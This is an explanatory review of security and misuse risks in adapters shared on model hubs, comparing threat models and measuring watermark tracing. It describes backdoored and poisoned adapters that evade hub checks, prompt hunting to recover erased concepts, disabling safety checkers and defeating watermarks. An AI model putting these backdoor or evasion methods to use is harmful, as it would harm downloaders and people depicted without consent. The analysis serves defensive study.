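# Security and misuse risks of sharing fine-tuned concepts and adapters on model hubs

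## How a learned concept is made, published and used

A model hub is a website where people publish and download machine-learning models. Hugging Face hosts all kinds of models, while Civitai specialises in models that generate images. Many of the files people share on these sites are adapters. An adapter is a small file of learned changes that works only when loaded into a large general model, called the base model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. It adds a concept that the base model draws badly or not at all, such as a painter's style, a cartoon character, a handbag or a particular person's face. A handful of example images can be enough to train one.

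Sharing concepts and adapters can harm several groups of people. An owner, who holds the rights in the example pictures, may publish an adapter in good faith and find that strangers use it to make propaganda or pornography. An uploader can copy someone else's file against its licence, or publish one that hides something from the people who download it. The person whose face an adapter reproduces may never have agreed to it. Researchers who design safeguards commonly assume that the hub is honest and controls who gets which file, so their safeguards depend heavily on what a hub can control, which depends on how the technology works.

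### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion belongs to the family of latent diffusion models, which have two main parts, as Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, explain. One is an autoencoder. Its encoder squeezes a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into a picture. The other is a denoising network that works on latents alone. To train it, developers take the latent *z* of a captioned picture, add random noise ε in an amount that depends on a time step *t*, and have the network *f* predict the added noise from the noisy latent *z*ₜ, the step and the caption. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

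L = E ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c(y))‖²

Here *y* is the caption, *c(y)* is its encoding as numbers, and E is the average over pictures, captions, noise and time steps. Training adjusts the model's weights until L is small. The model that Gal and colleagues used has 1.4 billion weights.

Generation runs the other way. The program starts from pure random noise. At every step the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and the program takes part of it away:

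zₜ₋₁ = pₜ (zₜ − qₜ f(zₜ, t, c(y))) + σₜ ε

The noise schedule fixes the numbers pₜ, qₜ and σₜ. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into an image. A different random start gives a different image for the same prompt, so a single adapter can produce any number of images. *Catch You Everything Everywhere* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) lists faster recipes, such as DDIM and Euler. Whoever runs the model chooses the recipe and the number of steps.

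A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a stored vector for each one, called its embedding, and transforms these vectors into the encoding *c(y)*. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then connect the text to the image. Each patch of the latent supplies a query, and each token supplies a key and a value. The layer multiplies the token vectors by two weight matrices to get the keys and values. It then compares each query with the keys and mixes into the patch the values of the tokens that match best. A new concept can therefore be added through the embeddings or the weights.

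### New words and new weights

Gal and colleagues chose the list of embeddings. Their method, textual inversion, starts from the trouble that some things defeat description. They hired annotators to describe objects in up to 30 words, and the pictures that the model made from these captions still missed details such as the colour pattern on a teapot. So they added a made-up word, S*, and searched for a vector to go with it. They took three to five pictures of the object, paired them with neutral captions such as "A photo of S*", and minimised the loss L again, this time keeping the network and the text encoder frozen and letting only the vector *v* change:

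v* = arg min over v of E ‖ε − f(zₜ, t, c(y))‖²

The search began from the vector of a rough word for the object, such as "cat", and ran for 5,000 steps on two graphics processors. A user can then use S* in a prompt like any other word, for example to ask for an oil painting of S* hanging on a wall. The whole concept is one vector, which in the first Stable Diffusion models has 768 numbers and takes up a few kilobytes.

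Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) objected in the same month, in *DreamBooth*, that a vector can only steer the model towards something it could already draw, so they retrained the model's weights. They captioned every example picture "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare string with almost no prior meaning in the model and "dog" ties the new subject to dogs in general. They chose a rare string because ordinary words keep their old meanings, and the tokenizer may split a random string such as "xxy5syt00" into single letters, which also have strong associations in the model.

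Retraining on so few pictures causes what Ruiz and colleagues named language drift, in which the model gradually loses the ability to draw other dogs. To counter this, they added a second term to the loss, which also trains the model on about 1,000 dog pictures generated by the original model. About 1,000 training steps, which took five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor, gave good results. In their user study, people preferred DreamBooth to textual inversion for likeness to the subject by 68% to 22%, and for fidelity to the prompt by 81% to 12%. Ruiz and colleagues were testing their own method, and they used objects and pets, so the study is weak evidence about faces.

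DreamBooth's drawback is that it may change every weight, so the result is a complete new model, and full image models are often larger than 5 gigabytes, according to *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

### LoRA and its arithmetic

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the idea of changing the weights and shrinks the file. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models a year before the image methods appeared. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices: a layer takes a list of numbers *x* and returns W₀x. Ordinary retraining replaces W₀ with W₀ + ΔW, and ΔW has as many entries as W₀. Hu and colleagues conjectured that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than that, and they forced it to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A. With a scaling factor α, the layer then computes:

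h = W₀x + αBAx

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, A has *r* rows and *k* columns, and B has *d* rows and *r* columns. The rank, *r*, is small. Each row of A measures how far the input points in one direction, and the matching column of B is added to the output in proportion to that measurement. A rank-8 adapter has eight such pairs in each layer it modifies. During training, W₀ stays frozen and only A and B change. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter has no effect.

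*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of values a LoRA of rank r stores for a d × k weight matrix as r × (d + k). In the first Stable Diffusion models, one of the matrices that turn token vectors into keys is 320 × 768 and holds 245,760 numbers. At rank 8, a LoRA stores 8 × (320 + 768) = 8,704 numbers for it, about 3.5% of the original. The saving is greater for larger matrices at the same rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 LoRA stores 65,536 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million, or 0.4%.

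In an extreme case reported by Hu and colleagues, a rank-4 adapter for two matrices per layer of the language model GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, while the full model, with 175 billion weights, took up 350 gigabytes. One copy of the model plus a hundred adapters would need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Quality hardly suffered in their tests. On a standard set of language tasks, a mid-sized model averaged 89.0 with 0.8 million trainable weights, compared with a previously published 88.9 for retraining all 355 million.

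Chen and colleagues report that an adapter for an image model is typically about 100 megabytes, so someone who already has the base model can store hundreds of them on an ordinary disk. Feng and colleagues attribute the wide circulation of textual inversions to their even smaller size. Small files are also easy for strangers to copy and host again, so copies may remain available after a hub withdraws the original.

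### Trigger words, strength and merging

An adapter's page usually gives a trigger word, an idea derived from DreamBooth's [V]. The trainer puts this word in the captions of the example pictures, and users include it in a prompt to call up the concept. Textual inversion requires the word because the new vector is used only where the prompt contains it. A loaded LoRA changes the weights for every prompt, so leaving out its trigger word may weaken the concept but does not switch the adapter off.

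The factor α sets the concept's strength. At zero the base model is unchanged, and higher values make the concept more pronounced, often until the picture starts to break up. Hu and colleagues and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) use α for a constant in the training set-up, which Hu and colleagues also divide by the rank, while Chen and colleagues use it for the setting that a user changes when making pictures. Misuse depends on the user's setting, which the owner cannot fix in advance.

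Because an adapter is a term added to the base weights, a user can merge it permanently by computing W = W₀ + αBA and storing the sum. Hu and colleagues proposed this for speed, since a merged model runs as fast as the base model. They also pointed out that subtracting αBA restores the original weights, which requires having A and B. Several adapters can be merged together, as W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂, and Chen and colleagues give the example of combining a "cyberpunk style" with "celestial lighting". The merged file is as large as the base model and contains only the sums, so a downloader cannot tell from the weights alone which adapters went into it. Adapters can also be combined for misuse. A downloader can load a harmless portrait adapter with one that unlocks sexual content, and the portrait adapter's owner has no say.

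### One adapter from training to download

Suppose an illustrator wants to let others draw in the illustrator's own style. The illustrator gathers pictures and gives each one a caption containing the trigger word. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that guidance on Civitai suggests 20 to 30 pictures for Flux, though some popular adapters were trained on about 200. Training can take as little as 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but that figure comes from an online tutorial and is probably a best case. The procedure is the same whoever owns the pictures or appears in them, so it also works on photographs of a neighbour.

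The illustrator then creates a page on a hub and uploads the file with a description, tags, sample images, the trigger word and a licence, which may, for instance, rule out commercial use. The page also names the base model that the adapter fits. Civitai warns users that incompatible combinations may give unexpected or poorer results. At this stage the hub can still inspect the file, refuse it, attach terms of use, and record who uploads and downloads it.

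A downloader saves the file, opens it in an image program on their own computer, picks a strength and types a prompt. The hub no longer has technical control at this point, because the copy works without a connection to the site. Hawkins and colleagues observe that people who run open models on their own machines also escape the oversight of the model's developer. Chen and colleagues add that an offline user can turn off the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion. The hub can still delete the page or ban an account, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a report by the technology news site 404 Media, describes how users who had saved adapters from Civitai uploaded them to another hub after a ban.

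### When the hub runs the adapter

A hub has more control over an adapter that never leaves its servers, because it handles both the prompt and the resulting image and can block either. Civitai runs its own image generator, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* explains that users pay for images with Buzz, a currency of the site. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the site's changelog, lists new models for the generator in November 2026, along with an expanded Training Studio for making adapters.

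A hub can also interfere with image generation on its own site. In December 2023 Civitai's staff published an embedding, the kind of file that textual inversion produces, designed to keep childlike features out of images. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported, based on an archived copy of the file's page, that the site had applied the embedding to more than 1.4 million pictures by 5 December. Hubs cannot apply such a filter to pictures that people generate on their own computers.

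This kind of control can still fail. Chen and colleagues used ordinary public LoRAs in Civitai's online generator and obtained images that the site claims to prevent. They give two examples but no failure rate, so their work doesn't establish how often the filters fail.

### The growth of the hubs

The textual inversion and DreamBooth papers appeared in August 2022, the same month as Stable Diffusion's public release, and Civitai opened that November. People training models soon combined DreamBooth's method with LoRA's small files, and Feng and colleagues already listed the combination among personalisation techniques in 2023. Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer base model, in August 2024.

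In its spring report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the site had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and that users increasingly make their own adapters and other derivatives. By late October 2026, the site's public listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 models. Both model counts include text, image, video and other models. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads.

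Civitai is smaller and more specialised. Wagner and Cetinić (2026) call it the most active platform for sharing open text-to-image models in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, for which they gathered data on more than 230,000 models and 40 million user-made images. According to TechTactician's blog post *6 Sites Like Civitai*, Civitai moved all mature content to a sister site in April 2026, largely because of pressure from payment processors.

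Adapters were used with text models before image models. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes them as plug-ins that people can combine so that a model can handle tasks no single adapter was made for. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, including merged and fully retrained models as well as adapters. A text adapter may add a skill or writing style where an image adapter adds a face, but both use the formula W₀ + αBA, and the hub has no control over downloaded copies of either.

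## The published threat models and their assumptions

Researchers who propose a safeguard for shared adapters, or an attack on them, usually begin with a threat model, which states what needs protecting, who might attack it, what the attacker can do and whom the defender may trust. It normally also lists the attacks it excludes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in a survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, that differences in these assumptions determine whether two methods can be compared. The assumptions vary widely in work on adapters, and a party treated as the victim in one paper may be the attacker in another.

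The threat models are easier to compare using the earlier example of the illustrator who published a style adapter. Suppose the illustrator trained it on their own drawings and the licence forbids commercial use. One downloader, the print seller, sells pictures made with the adapter and claims they are hand-drawn. Another, the pornographer, makes sexual images in the illustrator's recognisable style. The copier uploads a doctored version of the adapter under a new name.

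### An honest owner and a dishonest downloader

Feng and colleagues' threat model for textual inversions has three parties. The owner holds the copyright in a concept made from personal images, such as artworks or portraits, and publishes it for sharing and for profit. The hub displays the concept, sets terms of use and keeps records of uploads and downloads. The attacker downloads the concept and runs Stable Diffusion locally to pass off generated pictures as handmade, damage someone's reputation or spread fakes. This attacker can choose any prompt and generation settings, retouch the finished pictures and tamper with the concept file, but does not have the images used to make the concept.

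Feng and colleagues propose a watermark, a hidden code that the hub can read from pictures made with the concept. The owner prepares many versions, each with its own code, and the hub gives different versions to different users and records who received which. When a suspicious picture turns up, the hub reads the code, finds the account, and can block it or take legal action. The hub acts only after the harm because Feng and colleagues assume that it cannot tell malicious users from honest ones by their downloads.

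This model fits the print seller best, because the illustrator can spot a print, the hub can read the code, and the seller has plainly broken the terms. The hub could trace the pornographer in the same way, but only if the illustrator or the hub comes across the images.

Feng and colleagues exclude attackers who can collect the training images, since they could train their own textual inversion. That is a fair boundary for a paper about marking a file, but illustrators commonly show their work online, and someone who saves 20 drawings from a portfolio can train an inversion without taking anything from the hub.

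In *LoRAShield*, Chen and colleagues keep the same three parties and have the hub act before it releases the adapter. The owner trains a LoRA on private images, such as portraits or product photos, and fears that strangers will use it to fabricate rumours about them. The owner asks the hub to edit the file so that it no longer draws an unwanted concept, such as nudity. The attacker has complete control over the edited file but has neither the training images nor the original adapter. The hub doesn't have the private training images either, and it must work fast because thousands of adapters may arrive in a short time.

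Chen and colleagues assume a motivated and skilled attacker, who could try four things:

- hunt for prompts that bring the erased concept back, including strings of gibberish
- load a second adapter that supplies what the edit removed
- move the adapter to a different base model
- retrain the adapter on harmful pictures

The paper tests only prompts and added adapters. It leaves out incompatible base models because, it argues, an adapter produces poor images on them and this attacker wants convincing ones. It leaves out retraining because it argues that this would degrade what the adapter did well.

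The argument about base models is sound across model families but weaker within one family. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how people routinely use a LoRA made for one community variant of a base model on another variant. The *LoRAShield* experiments cover part of this gap, since they use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two popular variants of it. *LoRAShield* and *Customization under Fire* share a first author, Jiahao Chen, and several other authors.

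Chen and colleagues acknowledge more about retraining in their discussion of limitations than in their threat model. They write that a stronger attacker could use the protected adapter to generate pictures and train a new LoRA on them. They respond that they aim to make misuse harder, and that nobody has managed to rule out every jailbreak of a language model either. The edit's value depends on how much harder it makes misuse. Since training a LoRA takes little time or money, the edit probably deters casual users far better than anyone with a grudge.

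In the illustrator's case, editing helps against the pornographer but not the print seller. A print of a harmless landscape breaks the licence without containing any forbidden concept for the hub to erase.

### A dishonest uploader

In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) treat the uploader as the suspect, who may omit or obscure the description, trigger word and sample images. A moderator at the hub has the adapter and its base model and can read the weights and generate images, but has no training images, trigger word or list of things to look for. The moderator must find a prompt that brings out what the adapter mainly learned.

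Qiu and colleagues look for one dominant concept per adapter, reasoning that the uploader's main target appears in all the training examples and should therefore leave the strongest trace in the weights. They accept that an adapter with several equally strong concepts may need repeated searches, and their results do not cover adapters already merged into a base model. They intend the output as evidence for a human reviewer and do not want it to trigger removal by itself. They also warn that a search that finds nothing does not show an adapter to be harmless.

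Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider an easier task for the hub in *What Lurks Within?* The checker starts with a known concept, such as a celebrity or a cartoon character, and uses a few pictures of it to test whether a shared model has learned it. They chose named concepts because moderators and lawyers usually pursue clearly defined things. They also assume the checker can obtain the base model, which is reasonable for a LoRA.

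The illustrator described the original adapter honestly, so neither method would uncover anything there. Both could help detect the copier's renamed file. A moderator using Qiu and colleagues' method might recover pictures in the illustrator's style from it, but someone would still have to recognise whose style it was. The illustrator could supply drawings for comparison using Yuan and colleagues' method, but they tested it on celebrities, cartoon characters, video games and films, so its accuracy on a drawing style is unknown.

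In another group of papers the downloader is the victim. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uploads an attractive LoRA with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a secret cue. The cue is an ordinary adjective placed before the adapter's normal trigger word. In the paper's example, "car" still produces a car, but "cool car" produces a cat. A real attacker would replace the cat with advertising, political propaganda or extremist material. The attacker needs only a public base model, a small set of pictures and modest computing power. Lyu and colleagues assume that hubs generally do not check adapters for backdoors.

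The attacker in *Customization under Fire* has similarly modest means and does not know which base model or other adapters people will use with the file. One version of the attack makes common words trigger a promotional message, so ordinary users set it off by accident. The other hides an ability to make harmful pictures that only someone with a secret key can use. To attract downloads, the attacker copies a popular paid adapter and offers the poisoned copy for free. People who merge it into their own models and upload the result unknowingly spread the payload.

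The copier does almost exactly this to the illustrator, perhaps also attracting users by allowing commercial use of the new version. But the threat model includes only users, hubs and the poisoner, and leaves out the illustrator, who loses credit and readers to the copy.

Threat models for language model adapters make much the same assumptions. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a producer publishes an adapter for a stated task, and a consumer merges it with the named base model and uses it. The consumer can read the weights but has no independent way to check the training data, the training procedure or who made the file. The producer controls all of these, writes the description, and can test the adapter on any input before publishing. Li and colleagues list this as one of four attack routes, along with tampering with someone's training data, editing a model's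 weights directly and misusing a company's paid fine-tuning service. They say that most papers assume tampered training data.

### The depicted person as defender

In some threat models, the defender is the person whose face a model might reproduce. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026), this person slightly alters their photographs before anyone trains on them, so that a model trained on the altered versions fails to reproduce their face. Earlier methods took from several seconds to tens of minutes per photograph, so protecting an album could take a long time. The paper proposes a protective model that developers train once and then apply to any new photograph. This kind of protection does not help with photographs already in circulation.

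*PersGuard* (2025) relies on the company that distributes a base model to protect people's faces. At the request of individuals or government agencies, the company builds a backdoor into the model. If someone then trains the model on a protected face, it produces a warning pattern or an empty background instead of the person. This does not stop an attacker who starts from a clean base model. The paper sets this case aside on the grounds that most malicious users cannot train a model from scratch and depend on public ones from sites such as Hugging Face or Civitai. That is true, but these sites also offer base models without the protection, so an attacker can easily avoid it.

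*IDDM* (2026) assumes that a user gives private photographs to an authorised service, which returns a personalised model that can generate pictures of the user. It also assumes that the photographs and the model stay private, and that the only exposure comes from generated pictures the user publishes. This threat model does not cover a person who uploads an adapter of their own face to a hub.

All three approaches offer little to the illustrator, who wants other people to use the style and objects only to some of the uses.

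### The models compared

The table sets out the roles and exclusions side by side.

| Threat model | What it protects | Attacker | What the attacker can do | Trusted party | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The owner's rights and reputation | Downloader | Use any prompt and settings; alter the concept file or the pictures | Hub | Attackers who collect the training images |
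| Chen and colleagues (*LoRAShield*) | The owner's interests and reputation | Downloader | Control the edited adapter fully; hunt for prompts; add other adapters | Hub | Other base models; retraining |
| Qiu and colleagues | The hub's knowledge of what it hosts | Uploader | Control training; hide the description, trigger word and samples | Hub moderator | Merged adapters; a full list of an adapter's concepts |
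| Yuan and colleagues | Named characters and celebrities | Uploader | Leave out trigger words; give misleading tags | Whoever audits for the hub | Concepts that nobody has named |
| Lyu and colleagues | Downloaders and the hub's reputation | Uploader | Train a backdoored LoRA cheaply on a public base model | None with the means to check | Tampering with the base model |
| *Customization under Fire* | Downloaders | Uploader | Control only their own adapter, on consumer hardware | Hub, which does not inspect weights | General hubs such as Hugging Face; later rescans and user reports |
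| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Whoever deploys a text adapter | Adapter producer | Control the data, training and description; test before release | None | Use with a base model other than the named one |
| *PersGuard* | Particular faces and copyrighted patterns | Anyone who trains on protected pictures | Retrain a public base model | Company distributing the base model | Attackers who choose a clean model |
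| *IDDM* | The identity of the user in published pictures | Anyone who sees those pictures | Exploit the published pictures | Authorised training service | Leaks of the photographs or the model |
| *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* | A person's likeness | Anyone who trains on their photographs | Train on a handful of photographs | None; the person acts alone | Photographs that went out unaltered |

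The first two threat models both assume a single hub that is honest and able to perform its role, and an uploader who owns what they upload. Some of these assumptions are more realistic than others.

### More than one hub

Feng and colleagues assume that users get the concept from the hub that keeps the records. If the print seller instead took the illustrator's adapter from a second site, where an earlier downloader had reposted it, every copy there would carry the reposter's code. The print would then lead back to the reposter's account, and the seller would stay unknown. The reposter may have broken the terms of use by redistributing the adapter, but did not sell the print. Such reposting does happen: 404 Media reported that users moved adapters from Civitai to another hub after a ban.

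The edit in *LoRAShield* survives reposting better because it changes the weights themselves, so the protection travels with the file. But *LoRAShield* assumes that the attacker never had the unedited adapter, so the owner has to request the edit on every hub before the first release. If an illustrator published an adapter last year and requests an edit today, the copies people already have will remain unprotected.

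Each hub can search its own users' uploads for hidden concepts without cooperating with other hubs, but merging complicates this. *Customization under Fire* treats merging and re-uploading as everyday behaviour and as the main way a poisoned adapter spreads, while Qiu and colleagues exclude merged adapters from their experiments.

### What an honest hub can do

Feng and colleagues trust the hub because it has a reputation to protect. Their scheme requires a lot of trust, because the hub holds every version of a concept and knows which user received which. A dishonest employee or an intruder could generate a picture with the version of the illustrator's adapter issued to an innocent user. The code would then point to that user, because the watermark cannot show who generated the picture.

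A hub's reputation with its users may also depend on how much it offers. In *LoRAShield*, Chen and colleagues write that Civitai puts the variety of its models ahead of rigorous vetting, and a few paragraphs later they make a trusted hub the defender. These statements are compatible if trust means only that the hub would run the editing tool as intended, but they are harder to reconcile if the hub must also spend money and risk annoying uploaders.

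An honest hub may still be unable to detect harmful uploads. According to Yuan and colleagues, Civitai relies mainly on tags that uploaders supply, such as "real people", which users apply inconsistently and can easily get round. *Customization under Fire* describes hubs that screen preview images and compare files to catch reposts but lack tools to look for malicious behaviour in the weights. Its researchers uploaded poisoned adapters to Civitai and Liblib, another image-model hub, and the files passed both sites' standard checks. The researchers kept the files private, deleted them straight after the tests, and make no claim about later rescans or user complaints, so the result is good evidence about checks at upload but weak evidence about what a hub would catch over several months.

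Both owner-centred safeguards would need new work from hubs. For the watermark, a hub must store many versions of each concept and serve them user by user, and for the edit, it must run an editing service. Chen and colleagues downloaded an adapter from Civitai and edited it themselves, so their case study shows that the edit works on a file from a real hub, but not whether Civitai would adopt it.

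### An uploader who is not the owner

Feng and colleagues and *LoRAShield* both assume, without giving a reason, that the uploader and the owner are the same person. The assumption fits the illustrator but not many of the papers' own examples.

Feng and colleagues illustrate misuse with a concept of Donald Trump, which an attacker uses to generate scenes of his arrest and jailing. Their threat model assumes that the concept's owner has the rights to the images used to train it and is harmed when others misuse it. But whoever trains a Trump concept has no claim to his face, and probably none to the photographs, which normally belong to photographers or their agencies. A fake arrest picture harms Trump himself, who has no role in the threat model.

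The same thing happens in *LoRAShield*. The threat model describes an owner who shares a LoRA of their own portrait and fears rumours about themselves. The experiments use pictures of Trump generated with an adapter from Civitai, the opening examples of misuse come from adapters of Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and the case study uses an adapter of a Chinese actress. The references credit these adapters to accounts such as "coplasx" and "malcolmrey". The paper calls such uploaders genuine or legitimate users and describes the misuse as damaging their interests and reputation.

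Suppose the illustrator trains a second adapter on press photographs of an actor without the actor's permission. With the watermark, the hub could trace a downloader who makes a fake nude of the actor. It could not trace the illustrator, who can make the same picture with the unmarked original. With the edit, the illustrator decides which concepts the hub removes, so the hub may remove nudity but leave fake endorsements. The actor may also object to the whole adapter.

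The threat models that assume a dishonest uploader do only slightly better, because they address deception and this adapter involves none. If its page names the actor and shows the actor's face, the adapter has no undisclosed concept for Qiu and colleagues to discover and no backdoor to harm a downloader. The audit of Yuan and colleagues comes closest to being useful, since the actor's photographs can serve as the reference pictures. The hub can use it to confirm that the adapter draws the actor, but not to find out whether the actor agreed.

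Defences that the depicted person initiates also fail in this case. The actor never had the chance to alter the press photographs. A base-model company could protect the actor's face on request, as in *PersGuard*, but the illustrator could simply use another base model.

To include the depicted person in the exchange, a hub would have to check that person's consent. *LoRAShield* keeps the training images from the hub to protect the uploader's privacy, so the hub cannot see whose photographs were used to train an adapter or where they came from. It would have to take the uploader's word that the person consented.

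## Experiments with watermarks that trace the downloader

Feng and colleagues' tracing scheme, concept watermarking, hides a different code in each downloader's copy of a textual inversion. The scheme needs both the trustworthy hub discussed above and a program that can reliably read the code from a picture that someone generated, and perhaps altered, at home.

### Training the encoder and the decoder

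Suppose the illustrator publishes the style as a textual inversion, and the print seller's copy carries the eight-bit code 01101001. A neural network called the encoder hides the code in the concept, which is a list of 768 numbers. It repeats the eight bits 96 times to match that length, then combines the two lists into a slightly altered vector. A second network, the decoder, is an image-recognition network that reads the code from a finished picture. For each bit, it scores 0 and 1 and picks the value with the higher score.

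The two networks learn together, while Stable Diffusion stays frozen. In each round, the program generates one picture with the original vector and several with differently coded vectors, then adjusts both networks to reduce a combined loss:

L = L_CLIP + L_Msg + λL_Reg + μL_Cst

- L_Msg is the penalty for bits that the decoder gets wrong.
- L_CLIP is the penalty for coded pictures whose content drifts away from the uncoded one, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares the content of images.
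- L_Reg is the squared distance between the original vector and the coded one. Its weight λ is 10, and the program drops it after it has fallen below a set threshold 200 times.
- L_Cst compares the directions in which different codes push the vector and penalises similar ones, so that tampering is less likely to turn one code into another. Its weight μ is 0.01.

To learn from a misread bit, training has to work backwards from the picture, through the denoising steps, to the vector. Doing this for every step takes too much memory, so Feng and colleagues went back through only the last three. They cite earlier research finding that diffusion models follow the prompt mostly in the early steps and work on visual quality in the late ones. In a test on one concept, the decoder misread 24.0% of bits when training went back one denoising step, 13.0% with two and 0.3% with three. All the runs stopped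 after 10,000 training steps, when the one-step version was still improving slowly, so the gap may partly reflect slower learning.

In a final stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and continue training the decoder on pictures they have blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged. The illustrator would have to repeat the procedure for each new concept. Feng and colleagues chose this design because an encoder and decoder shared by many concepts would give attackers a fixed target to study.

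### Marking the training pictures instead

Feng and colleagues tested a simpler approach, which was to put an ordinary invisible watermark on the example pictures and let the concept pick it up during training. With three standard image watermarks, the decoders misread between 50.0% and 52.1% of the bits, no better than chance, and did not recover any code exactly. Textual inversion compresses a handful of pictures into one vector, and the faint pixel patterns that made up the marks were lost in the process.

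Some newer marks designed to survive training do better. *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on faces, Pokémon and paintings. After textual inversion or LoRA training, detection accuracy was about 98% to 100% for DiffusionShield but only about 53% to 57% for SIREN. The paper also presents a way to remove such marks from the pictures before training without harming the result.

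If a mark on the training pictures survives training, it identifies whose pictures went into the concept, but every downloader would get the same mark. To tell downloaders apart this way, the illustrator would have to mark the pictures again and train a new concept for each downloader. With concept watermarking, the trained encoder can produce another coded copy of the concept almost immediately.

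### How often the decoder reads the code

Feng and colleagues tested the system on ten concepts (five people, two art styles and three objects) with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and eight-bit codes. With plain prompts such as "a photo of" the concept, the decoder recovered the whole code from 97.4% of pictures and misread 0.3% of bits. The watermarked concepts remained usable, and their pictures scored 79.7 for similarity to pictures from the original concepts, compared with 81.5 between two batches from the originals.

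Prompts that put the concept in varied scenes lowered exact recovery to 83.7%. This figure is more relevant to misuse, since someone making propaganda or fake endorsements will rarely ask for a plain portrait. Switching to Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave 87.5% exact recovery. Editing the finished pictures lowered exact recovery moderately, to 89.2% after JPEG compression, 80.8% after cropping and 78.2% after adding noise.

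Tampering with the concept file did much more harm. Rescaling the vector (multiplying all its numbers by the same factor) cut exact recovery to 26.6%, and smoothing it cut recovery to 34.1%. Across all ten concepts, rescaling lowered the likeness score only from 79.7 to 78.4, a smaller loss than the watermark itself had caused. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers who tamper this way must sacrifice likeness, which was true in their detailed test of one concept.

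In another test, an attacker generated pictures with a coded copy of a concept and trained a new concept on them. The decoder still read the original code exactly from 93.8% of the new concept's pictures, so the mark can pass from one concept to the next. The test used only one concept, probably an easy one, since the decoder had read its code from every picture before the attack.

In another test on one concept, the attacker trained a new encoder and used it to write a second code over the first. Exact recovery of the first code fell to 67.2%, though Feng and colleagues stress that the decoder still read 95.1% of the bits correctly. They present this as a forgery test, but the test measures how well the first code survives and doesn't show whether someone could deliberately plant a particular innocent user's code.

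### False matches

An eight-bit code has 2⁸ = 256 possible values. Suppose the hub has issued 255 of them and checks a picture that has no watermark, such as one drawn by hand. The decoder returns eight bits whether or not the picture contains a code. If those bits are random, the chance that they match a user's code is 255/256, or 99.6%, so the hub would wrongly accuse a user almost every time.

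Feng and colleagues found that their first decoder behaved almost randomly on clean images, meaning those without a watermark. They therefore trained the decoder to return a reserved code, 00000000, for clean images. With 255 codes issued, false matches on clean images fell to 2.83%, and the decoder read real codes only slightly less accurately.

That is a big improvement, but the decoder would still wrongly match 283 of every 10,000 clean pictures to an account. Suppose the hub checks 10,000 pictures in the illustrator's style, of which 100 came from coded copies and the rest from imitators who never downloaded anything. If the decoder performs as it did in the tests, the hub will correctly trace about 97 of the 100 and wrongly match about 280 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its matches will be correct.

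The risk of a false match depends on whether the hub tests a claim about a named user or searches all users for a match. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) call these verification and identification in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*. If an illustrator already suspects a particular print seller, a random code has a 1 in 256 chance of matching that seller's account. The watermark is therefore much better for supporting an existing suspicion than for finding suspects.

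Pictures that do contain a code can also point to the wrong person. Feng and colleagues estimate the chance of this as:

P(wrong user) = (1 − SR) × |M| / 2^q

SR is the share of codes that the decoder reads exactly, |M| is the number of codes issued, and *q* is the number of bits. With varied prompts and 255 codes, the result is 0.163 × 255/256, or about 16%, so roughly one in six pictures would implicate the wrong downloader. A hub could reduce this risk by requiring several pictures from the same source to give the same code.

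The formula assumes that a misread code is equally likely to be any of the others. The reported error rates suggest otherwise, since the average misread picture had fewer than two wrong bits out of eight. A hub could issue only codes that differ from one another in several bits, so that a small error usually produces an unused code, but it would then have far fewer than 255 codes.

### Codes for a million users

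Giving each of a million users a unique code takes at least 20 bits, which provide 1,048,576 values. About 95% of those values would be in use, so a random code would nearly always match someone. Reducing the chance of a random match to below one in a million takes 40 bits, because a million users would then hold fewer than one in a million of the possible codes.

Longer codes are harder to read. In a test on one concept, Feng and colleagues exactly recovered 99.2% of 4-bit codes, 98.0% of 8-bit codes and 90.6% of 12-bit codes. At 12 bits, the decoder misread 1.0% of individual bits. If that rate stayed the same and errors were independent, exact recovery would be 82% with 20 bits (0.99²⁰) and 67% with 40 (0.99⁴⁰). At the 3.6% error rate for varied prompts, it would be 48% and 23%. These projections are rough because errors tend to cluster in the same pictures, which makes exact recovery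 more common, while packing more bits into one vector would probably raise the error rate.

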